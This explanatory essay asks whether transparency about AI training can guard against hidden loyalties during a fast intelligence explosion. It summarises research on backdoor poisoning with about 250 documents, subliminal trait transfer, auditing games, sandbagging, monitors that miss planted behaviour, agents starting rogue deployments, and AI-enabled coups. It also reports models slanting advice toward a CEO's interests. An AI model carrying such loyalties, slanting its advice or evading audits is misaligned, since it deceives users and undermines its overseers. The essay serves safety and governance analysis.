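# Whether transparency alone can make an intelligence explosion safe, or whether pacing limits are also needed

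## The question: is it enough to see a fast takeoff?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained a thought experiment for decades, but AI companies now plan for it. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company judges the risks of new models, OpenAI warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts.

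People fear that in a fast takeoff, the AI might end up with goals that nobody chose, or somebody might choose its goals in secret. One proposed remedy is for companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, so that outsiders can check what went into them. Another is to slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed doing both. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would force more transparency from AI labs, spread power across more companies and countries, and delay superintelligence to 2040. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and also faster and cheaper. The question here is whether transparency would guard against both dangers without the delay.

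### How AI research could speed itself up

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on text or practice tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the weights toward values that would have scored better. This takes an enormous amount of compute, a word used for both the calculation and the hardware that performs it. After training, the company runs the finished model for its customers, a stage called inference.

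No one chooses a model's weights one by one, so people can't simply look up its goals in them. Much of the debate is therefore about the training process, because data, code and scoring rules leave a record that people can at least try to read.

Models improve because companies spend more compute on training them and because researchers find better algorithms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimated that the compute in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Multiplied together, that is more than a tenfold yearly gain. They also estimated that the number of AI workers could grow roughly 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. This is because running a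 model of fixed ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

Suppose AI systems one day contribute as much research as all human researchers do, and call each group's contribution one unit. A year later, on those trends, humans contribute 1.04 units and AIs contribute 25, so total effort has gone up thirteenfold. This is a crude guide to progress, which does not rise in proportion to effort and in some fields has to wait for slow experiments. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any gain from AIs becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to matter a lot.

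AI research is the field where gains can feed back on themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes systems that could handle all of AI development, from choosing a research question to testing the new model. These systems would build better AI researchers, which would then build even better ones. Better algorithms can run on existing chips, which weakens the objection, often made by sceptics, that new chips take too long to make.

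Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that AIs were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had fully automated its research. The takeoff is the period from fully automated research to superintelligence. Kokotajlo guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that it would last roughly a few months to a year.

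When research speeds up, people do not think or decide any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years with all their technological change, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, courts and safety auditors would face the same decisions with a tenth of the waking time, and publishing more documents would not give them more.

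### What a hidden loyalty is

A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition, deliberately trained into an AI, to serve a particular person, company or government. Many researchers call it a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) distinguishes it from the older idea of a backdoor. In a simple backdoor, a fixed trigger, such as a code phrase, sets off a fixed response. A model with a full hidden loyalty can advance its beneficiary's interests in situations that nobody foresaw, and otherwise look normal. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats a model that schemes in this way, without any trigger, as the most severe long-term threat of its kind. It judged in June 2026 that models could not yet do this on an attacker's behalf but might soon be able to.

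Misalignment, by contrast, means goals or tendencies that the developers did not intend. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) put eight frontier models through 5,757 trials in which each model advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. Without being told to, the models tilted their advice toward the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. That would be a problem in a real company, but it requires no plot by a developer. The bias came from the reporting line, so it would presumably follow whoever held the supervisor's post.

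A declared loyalty differs from a hidden one because it is not concealed. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training AI agents to protect the interests of the party they represent, for instance by keeping that party's private information from an opponent. Everyone can know whose side such an agent is on, just as everyone knows whom a defence lawyer works for.

These differences make openness to outside checks more useful against planted loyalties than against accidental misalignment. A person has to plant a hidden loyalty, at least at first, by writing an instruction, slipping in some data or changing a scoring rule, and a full record of training should contain traces of that act. Accidental misalignment involves no such act, and a sufficiently capable misaligned AI might conceal the problem itself.

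In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude advised people choosing between a better-paid job and one they felt more passionate about. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude's answers alone cannot show whether Anthropic planted this bias or it arose by accident during training. Kokotajlo argued that people could check if the training record were public, though he expected many grey cases.

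### Why it matters who the AI serves

How much damage a hidden loyalty can do depends on what work institutions have handed to AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report. Seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can stall or leak. If AI systems do those jobs, a would-be ruler needs fewer accomplices, and a very small group, or even one person, might be enough.

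The report describes three routes to a coup. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI project could build in hidden loyalties, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack. Transparency addresses hidden loyalties most directly. It helps much less against a president who openly replaces the officer corps with obedient machines, because the public already knows what is happening and the difficulty is stopping it.

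Automated research makes hidden loyalties more dangerous, because an AI that has one could pass it on to the successors it helps train. Ministries and armies might then use those models without ever having dealt with the person who planted the loyalty.

This analysis is hypothetical because no AI-enabled coup has happened, but milder cases may already exist. The AI Futures Project writes in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* that xAI and Google appear to have occasionally put hidden agendas into their models, so blatantly that the public noticed. If so, those episodes are better evidence that companies will slant a model than that they can hide the slant.

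### Three positions

The most optimistic view is that openness is enough, though its closest published defence doesn't quite say so. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, which tests frontier models, argues that full openness would radically simplify both finding good rules for AI development and enforcing them. Outsiders could learn which practices are frightening, and companies could stop using them. Openness would also make it much harder to put hidden loyalties into the AI systems that governments and militaries depend on. It might even slow development, since a company that must share every new algorithm gains little by racing to find one. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* makes a similar but narrower proposal, that a lab that starts using a model internally should also have to offer it to researchers at rival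 labs.

The AI Futures Project thinks transparency needs to be combined with a limit on the speed of AI development. It has high hopes for what it calls total research transparency, which means publishing nearly all frontier research immediately while keeping the model weights secured, and writes that this "basically kills" the threat of hidden loyalties. But when 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo which parts of the plan mattered most, he put avoiding an intelligence explosion first and transparency second. He also said that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

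A pacing limit is any rule that caps how fast AI capability may rise, or how high it may go, before a stated check is passed. Kokotajlo distinguishes rules that limit progress directly from safeguards that slow companies down as a side effect. A paperwork requirement that delays a lab by two weeks is not a pacing limit, because it sets no such cap.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether even transparency combined with pacing limits amounts to a working agreement. The essay welcomes open AI science but objects that the plan covers in great detail how to make compute use visible, and includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions once they could see it.

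Others think that neither openness nor a pacing limit is enough, and that development should stop. Kokotajlo attributes a version of this view to people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about losing control of AI. He says they expect human decision-makers to approve designs that only seem aligned, well before trustworthy AIs exist to help. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter called for a blanket ban on creating new models, and put the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98% if the major labs keep advancing roughly as they have. The commenter also argued that compulsory publication could speed up the discoveries it is meant to police, because fields advance when researchers share their insights freely. The project replied that a shutdown is a serious proposal and might be better than its own plan.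 Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt that plan.

### The argument in five premises

The case for joining openness to a pacing limit runs as follows.

1. Once AI systems run companies, ministries and armies, a hidden loyalty in them could give its beneficiary power that nobody can take back.
2. Publishing the training record exposes a hidden loyalty only if somebody independent of the developer understands the record in time to act.
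3. In a fast takeoff, AI systems produce new models faster than people can study them, and by methods that people increasingly cannot follow.
4. Other AI systems cannot close this gap on their own, because people would first have to establish that the checkers are free of hidden loyalties and misalignment.
5. Governments can set and enforce a pacing limit that keeps development within the range that people can check.

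If all five hold, openness protects against hidden loyalties only in company with a pacing limit, and the limit is worth having.

Someone who thinks openness is enough will probably attack premise 3 or premise 4, arguing that a worldwide crowd of experts might keep up or that AI checkers might earn trust quickly. Someone who wants development to stop can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, on the grounds that officials will set the limit too high or fail to maintain it. Much also depends on the timescale. "In time to act" could mean an afternoon or five years, and premise 3 is far easier to believe for a takeoff of three months than for one of ten years.

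### One chatbot, 100 million users

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a useful example for testing each premise. In it, a hundred million Americans use the same chatbot. Its maker says it favours nobody, but it has a hidden agenda and gently pushes the political views of the company's leaders or helps their preferred candidate.

No single conversation would look like propaganda. But if the chatbot changed the vote of one user in a thousand, that would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Such influence is plausible. Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, pointed to research by Jillian Fisher at the University of Washington in which even brief contact with a subtly biased chatbot began to shift people's views. Kokotajlo expects most American voters to be chatting with AIs by the 2028 election, and many to be getting their news through them.

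Suppose a university group reports that a company's chatbot slightly favours one candidate. The company denies planting any bias, but it might be lying. A government official might also have ordered the bias, it might have come from the training data, or the finding might be noise. Now suppose the law requires the company to publish its whole training record. People designed this model, and a few hundred specialists spend the spring reading the data and the code. In the summer, the company replaces it with a model that its AI systems designed in three weeks. The company publishes the full record for the new model too, and says again that the chatbot favours no candidate.

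## Opening AI research to outside view

No leading AI company publishes a training record as full as the one in this example. A common argument for secrecy is that openness would help rivals and hostile governments, and so make the race to powerful AI more reckless. Kokotajlo used to believe this, and his *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Many of its reasons reappear in the more radical proposal the AI Futures Project published a year later.

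### The case against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, harder competition and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. If the takeoff lasts between a few months and a year, as he now guesses, such a delay could hide most or all of it.

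Automation also makes secrecy easier. A company that replaces most of its researchers with AI systems has fewer employees who might talk, and it can watch the AIs far more closely than it could watch people.

Kokotajlo worries most about how few people would judge the system. A few dozen staff would have to work out whether the newest AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would face questions such as whether the AI should side with the company or the government if the two disagreed, and whether to spend time and money on a weaker system whose thoughts people could monitor. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did many calculations, argued, and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects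 equally serious disputes inside an AGI project, but with less calculation behind them. Outside experts could help, but officials would treat each one as a possible source of leaks.

Part of Kokotajlo's answer to the argument about rivals also comes from the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid the bomb from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo thinks China's government would likewise learn about an American AGI project through spying and hacking, even if the American public knew nothing. He also no longer thinks announcements would speed rivals up much, because he expects them to be racing about as hard as they can already. He says he is not confident in this reasoning, and the claim about rivals' speed looks like its weakest part, because a rival already trying its hardest could still use a good idea it had not thought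 of.

In 2025 he proposed only partial disclosure. Once its models passed a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model its own staff used. It would also publish a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. The model weights would stay secret to keep them from terrorists.

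Kokotajlo estimated that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models and the safety cases, but conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions. A commenter on the essay argued that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds the power, and that going public mostly changes who that is, because humanity has no reliable way to make such a choice together. That seems right, but Kokotajlo's argument needs only the weaker claim that a small group will find it harder to seize power when everyone else knows what its AI can do.

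### What total research transparency would open

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, goes much further. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into licensed data centres, which tech companies would still own and run. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites, and that the technology for monitoring them would take one or two years to get ready.

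The data centres would be of two kinds. Inference data centres would serve customers and host nearly all chatbots and AI agents. Anyone could send them any request, but only the output of an approved model could leave. Research data centres would handle all work on new models, from small experiments to full training runs. The project considers these much more dangerous, because someone could use one to start an intelligence explosion. AIs that do AI research would therefore run only in research data centres, under special controls.

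The companies would sort the information in a research data centre into three databases:

- The opaque internal database would hold the model weights, the numbers that a model computes while it runs, and some of the datasets and training settings. No human could look inside it directly, and that includes the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as the code, the prompts and the AIs' chains of thought, meaning the reasoning that a model writes out in readable language before it answers. Only people working within the security boundary could read it directly.
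- The public database would record everything that enters or leaves the research centre, and anyone could read it.

Any member of the public could request data from the transparent internal database. The only barrier would be a cap on outgoing data of about one megabyte per second. People would bid for a share of this bandwidth in a continuous auction, and whatever the winners took out would go into a public database that everyone could read for free.

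The cap is meant to protect the weights. If a model has a trillion weights and a thief can compress each one to a single byte, sending them all out at one megabyte a second would take about twelve days. The thief would have to win the entire auction for that whole time and disguise the data well enough to fool anyone reading the public copy. An algorithm, by contrast, may fit in a few pages, and the project accepts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

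A megabyte a second still adds up to 86 gigabytes of text a day, or roughly 14 billion words, and about 120,000 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. In the project's scenario, someone curious about a field of research would instead ask an AI to search the internal database and write a short report. So even at this stage, much of the public's view of the research would come through an AI.

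Outsiders could also do experiments, because anyone could buy compute inside a research data centre and get the same access to frontier development as the company's own researchers. A university group could follow a training run live, or test a half-trained copy of the model to find out when a behaviour first appeared. This is probably the most useful part of the design for someone who must judge whether a model is safe, because an experimenter can investigate questions that the writer of a document didn't think of or wasn't willing to address.

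### Who could see what under the four options

The project compares total research transparency with three alternatives. All four would keep the weights secure, let each government verify what the other was doing, and let the public use advanced AI models.

| Option | People inside the research data centre | Governments outside it | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | The same, and their auditors check that the logs are genuine | Nearly everything, with a right to buy compute and run experiments |
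| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors see the research | Auditors' reports, and whatever returning researchers tell them | Reports with some parts blacked out, and the finished models |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors see the research, but cannot leave or send messages out | Very little, so they must trust the auditors inside | The finished models only |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research takes place | Declarations of how owners use their compute, and site inspections | The existing models |

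The choice depends mostly on which failure worries people more. Opening up the research helps covert projects more, meaning AI efforts hidden from the parties to an agreement. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. But if the research stays closed, governments will write rules on the advice of a small group, many of whom work for the companies concerned. The AI Futures Project thinks bad rules are the greater danger.

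Filtered transparency could fail to expose a political slant in the chatbot with 100 million users. Suppose its maker and the US government favour the same candidate. The American auditors might be too busy to notice the slant, or might notice it and not mind. The Chinese auditors might also be too busy, or might not care who wins. Under total transparency, the other candidate's supporters could check for themselves, and they would have a strong motive to look carefully.

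Algorithmic security requires even more trust in the auditors, because they could say so little publicly that outsiders couldn't really question their judgement. This arrangement resembles the secret project that Kokotajlo described in 2025, except that two rival governments would each have people inside it.

A shutdown is the simplest option to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was doing large-scale research and wouldn't need to inspect the research itself. However, it gives up whatever people could learn by studying new models. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a shutdown of about six months in 2029.

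### What the openness is supposed to achieve

The most obvious benefit is that more people could work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals and behaviour their developers intend. In 2026 only a small fraction of the people qualified for this work have access to the latest models and evidence. The rest are at universities, nonprofits or companies that have fallen behind. Under total transparency they could all test the newest systems and build on each other's results.

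If AI research were public, experts could also speak freely about it. A government that wants to regulate a new training method today has to consult experts who know the method, and most of them work for the company that invented it. The project favors public debate, where academics and rival companies can point out mistakes. If a company complained that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, a court could examine the regulator's evidence and decide whether the rule was reasonable.

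The claim that compulsory sharing would weaken the race is more ambitious. It rests on the AI Futures Project's view that better algorithms are a leading company's main protection against competitors. The project's example is opaque reasoning, also called neuralese, in which a model thinks in internal numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers agree that losing readable chains of thought would be bad for safety, but each company has a reason to explore opaque reasoning in case a competitor gets there first. With total transparency, a company could see that no competitor was trying it. If it went ahead alone, it would make its own model harder to monitor, and its competitors would get the method the same day.

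This argument is good for algorithms but weaker for everything else. The plan lets companies withhold large parts of their training data, so they would still compete to have the best data and might put more effort into it. The project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, which would leave about a third private. A company with more chips than its competitors could also benefit more from a shared discovery. Total transparency would probably weaken the race without ending it, and the project itself calls transparency a second layer of defence, behind direct limits on progress.

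The case for easier enforcement seems stronger. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who wrote the Planned Obsolescence essay on total research transparency, points out that outsiders could see for themselves whether a company was following a rule, so regulators would not need to define every edge case in advance. For example, many companies have said they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought. That commitment is far too vague for an ordinary inspector to enforce, but researchers at competing companies would recognise a violation and gladly report it.

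An illegal training run would also be harder to hide from thousands of strangers than from a small team of overworked auditors, because a cheater can learn what the team usually checks but can't predict every analysis that strangers might run on the same logs. This assumes that the logs are complete, so the plan has American and Chinese auditors watch how each company makes them.

### Objections

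The AI Futures Project concedes that total transparency could encourage safety research done for show. A company that could not keep evidence of deception private might prefer to run tests that its model is sure to pass. With filtered transparency, only auditors and a few other companies would see an embarrassing result, so the company would have less reason to avoid testing for deception.

The right to run experiments would solve much of this, because outsiders could do the tests that the company avoided. But they would need money for compute, and they would have to think of the tests themselves. A company's engineers often know best where the problems are, and publicity might discourage them from running tests. Governments could pay for outside testing and protect companies that report problems honestly, but the published plan doesn't cover this.

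The loss of trade secrets is the bigger political obstacle. Cotra, who is enthusiastic about opening AI research, notes that it would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. The United States would also lose a large part of its lead over China. The project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the idea.

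One reply is that the secrets are not very safe anyway. In the project's view, it would be incredibly difficult to protect algorithms against a determined government, because researchers can carry them in their heads. This reply is only partly convincing, because a spy gets some of the secrets, late and at some risk, while total transparency would give everyone most of them immediately. The better reply is that the lead would matter less under a deal that slowed both countries down, but this means it would be hard to win support for openness without the slowdown. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that rivals are racing as hard as they can regardless, which would support openness even without a deal, but few companies are likely to risk their business on that argument.

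Critics of Plan A also object that it threatens privacy. Governments would have physical access to data centres that handle most of the world's AI use, to check that the rules are followed, and officials might start reading people's conversations. The plan lets some everyday use go unrecorded, though not on the most advanced models. In reply to one critic, Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if a much larger share went unrecorded. He also argued that governments could spy on AI users under most other plans too, and that users would have fewer other companies and countries to turn to. The privacy objection applies to monitoring how people use AI, and a government could require companies to open their research without such monitoring.

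Cotra concludes that the world will most likely have to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. Companies and governments have moved roughly in that direction in 2026, though not far.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought, and each answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

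METR negotiated this access. The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could redact or anonymise its private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have dropped out before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices.

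According to Cotra, who saw this process from the inside, METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question had to have an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model used opaque reasoning, and all four companies said no, but it could not ask open questions such as how a company trained its models, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

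For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When they could talk to a wider range of colleagues, new considerations came up straight away. This is direct evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that more reviewers notice more, though it is modest because the extra reviewers were only a few more specialists.

One METR employee got closer, in an exercise that began separately at the suggestion of an Anthropic staff member. The employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reported in March 2026 that the exercise had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The employee could not discuss the work even with their manager and, according to Cotra, gave no sign of it in their meetings throughout the three weeks. By comparison, Kokotajlo had proposed access for ten thousand researchers.

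A similar investigation later followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they took no payment for the assessment, and OpenAI could again redact non-public information. The researchers did not examine earlier episodes during training.

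The US government has so far asked for less. An executive order in June 2026 created a review period of up to 30 days in which companies may show their most cyber-capable models to security agencies before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and the agencies cannot block a release. The public also could not easily tell how the reviews worked, and in September a group of organisations was still asking the White House to publish its review framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

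On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an independent auditor. A committee of the company's board receives the results.

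The accord had no dates until December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The dates also allow an auditor to start work a month before the company has standards to measure against.

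Even a diligent audit would be narrow. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks for assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls cover areas like hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats. The university group that suspects a chatbot of favouring a candidate would learn nothing from such an audit unless the company chose to monitor for political slant and the board chose to publish the result.

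Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents leave doubt about whether it is obeying the law, or when the Commission needs to investigate serious risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

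This is closer to filtered transparency than to total transparency, because officials have to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Companies must also publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is not detailed enough for someone to search it for a planted bias. The Act exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market, so a company could dispute the Commission's right to examine a model it uses only for its own research. During a takeoff, such models would probably include the most capable ones in existence.

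## Checking a model for a hidden loyalty while people can follow its training

Suppose the university group that suspects the chatbot has a few months to work and gets everything the company now withholds: the full training record and a copy of the model to experiment on. People designed this model, so specialists can follow how the company trained it. The group can trace the model's development, search the training data, test the model's behaviour, and examine its internals. Finally, it can retrain the model without whatever looks suspicious and compare the two versions.

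Questioning a model may not reveal a hidden loyalty. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. One model ignored flaws in users' reasoning, and another left out obvious dangers. Five control models had no such habit. The researchers tried ten methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model with each method. The answers did not distinguish the models with bad habits from the controls.

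### Tracing the training record

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A full record would show what data the company used at each stage, where it came from, what the scoring rules rewarded, and who changed the data or the rules.

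In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared such a record to the ingredients label on food. A label lets outsiders check the company's claims, though it doesn't prove the food is healthy. If a company describes its AI as honest, experts could study whether the training rewards honesty, and what else it rewards.

Tracing works best on crude interference. If a scoring rule gave extra points for praising one candidate, for example, anyone who read it would see the problem, and the change log would show who added the rule.

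This check works less well when the slant comes from another model. Anthropic, for example, uses existing Claude models to generate training data and assess new models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A model can pass on its preferences through this work. Kim and Choi (2026) showed this with a standard form of reinforcement learning in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model with a hidden preference scored a student model's answers, and the student picked up the preference by training only on its own answers and those scores. Someone reading the training record would see only harmless answers and their scores.

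The group therefore also has to trace every model that wrote the chatbot's training examples or scored its answers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that generated it, may still work when reading the data does not. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but had learned it from other data, or was built on a different model, so the group should look first at judges closely related to the chatbot.

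Suppose that in the election case, no instruction or scoring rule in the record mentions either candidate, but the record shows that an earlier model from the same company scored the chatbot's answers to political questions. The group now has to audit both models, and the older one was trained with its own data and judges.

### Searching the data

The best evidence that auditors need the training data comes from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, which Samuel Marks and colleagues called an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model. Their methods included behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internals, and analysis of the training data.

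*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. AI agents later played the same auditing game, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that data search and tools for reading the model's internals were key to winning.

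This doesn't mean that auditors with data will catch a hidden objective three times out of four, because the game had only one model and four teams, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges this problem in a similar game about models that deliberately underperform. That game had ten models but only one team of auditors, which was enough to show how audits fail but not to estimate how often they succeed.

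A real search would also be much harder, because the data is vast and the part that matters may be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how few planted documents could corrupt a model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder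 to poison.

The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, the training data held roughly 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was planted.

No group of people can read 155 million documents, so an AI would have to flag the suspicious ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested such a monitor. The researchers trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would help one politician. They mixed training examples of this behaviour with ordinary conversations at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had a small AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

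| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations to expect in a sample of 100 | Conversations that got the top rating | How many of those were planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor succeeded in all three cases, because one correct flag can start an investigation. But each time it also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations out of roughly 90. At that rate, it would raise more than three million false alarms on 155 million documents. The samples are far too small to estimate the rate reliably, and auditors could use a better monitor or make several passes. Still, a search that works when a few per cent of the data is planted might be useless when only one document in 620,000 is.

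A loyalty seems to take much more data to train than a gibberish response, which helps auditors. In the same study, a model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations. A real loyalty would probably leave a larger trace than 250 documents, but the trace might also be much less blatant. The monitor was looking for conversations that encouraged political violence and sabotage, and it would presumably have more trouble detecting thousands of articles that are slightly biased toward a candidate.

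In some cases there may be nothing suspicious to read. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only three-digit numbers and the marks between them, and fine-tune a student model on these. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained no words.

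*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found that the effect extends beyond numbers to faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. Reading the sentences more carefully would not have revealed this influence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tried.

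Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and it usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. The study with eight new tasks doesn't settle the dispute, because it largely copied the original training set-up. Most of the evidence also comes from teachers and students built on the same model and concerns animal preferences, so a political loyalty might not spread as easily.

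The defences have had mixed results too. One approach estimates how much each training example influenced a given answer, then removes the most influential examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that this is not reliable. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a more promising method, which identified and prevented the transfer of a trait without harming the student's performance on its task.

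Even under total research transparency, some datasets would stay closed to everyone, so the group might be unable to read the data it most needs. Given what happened to the team without data in Anthropic's game, this is a serious weakness in a plan that relies on outsiders to find hidden loyalties.

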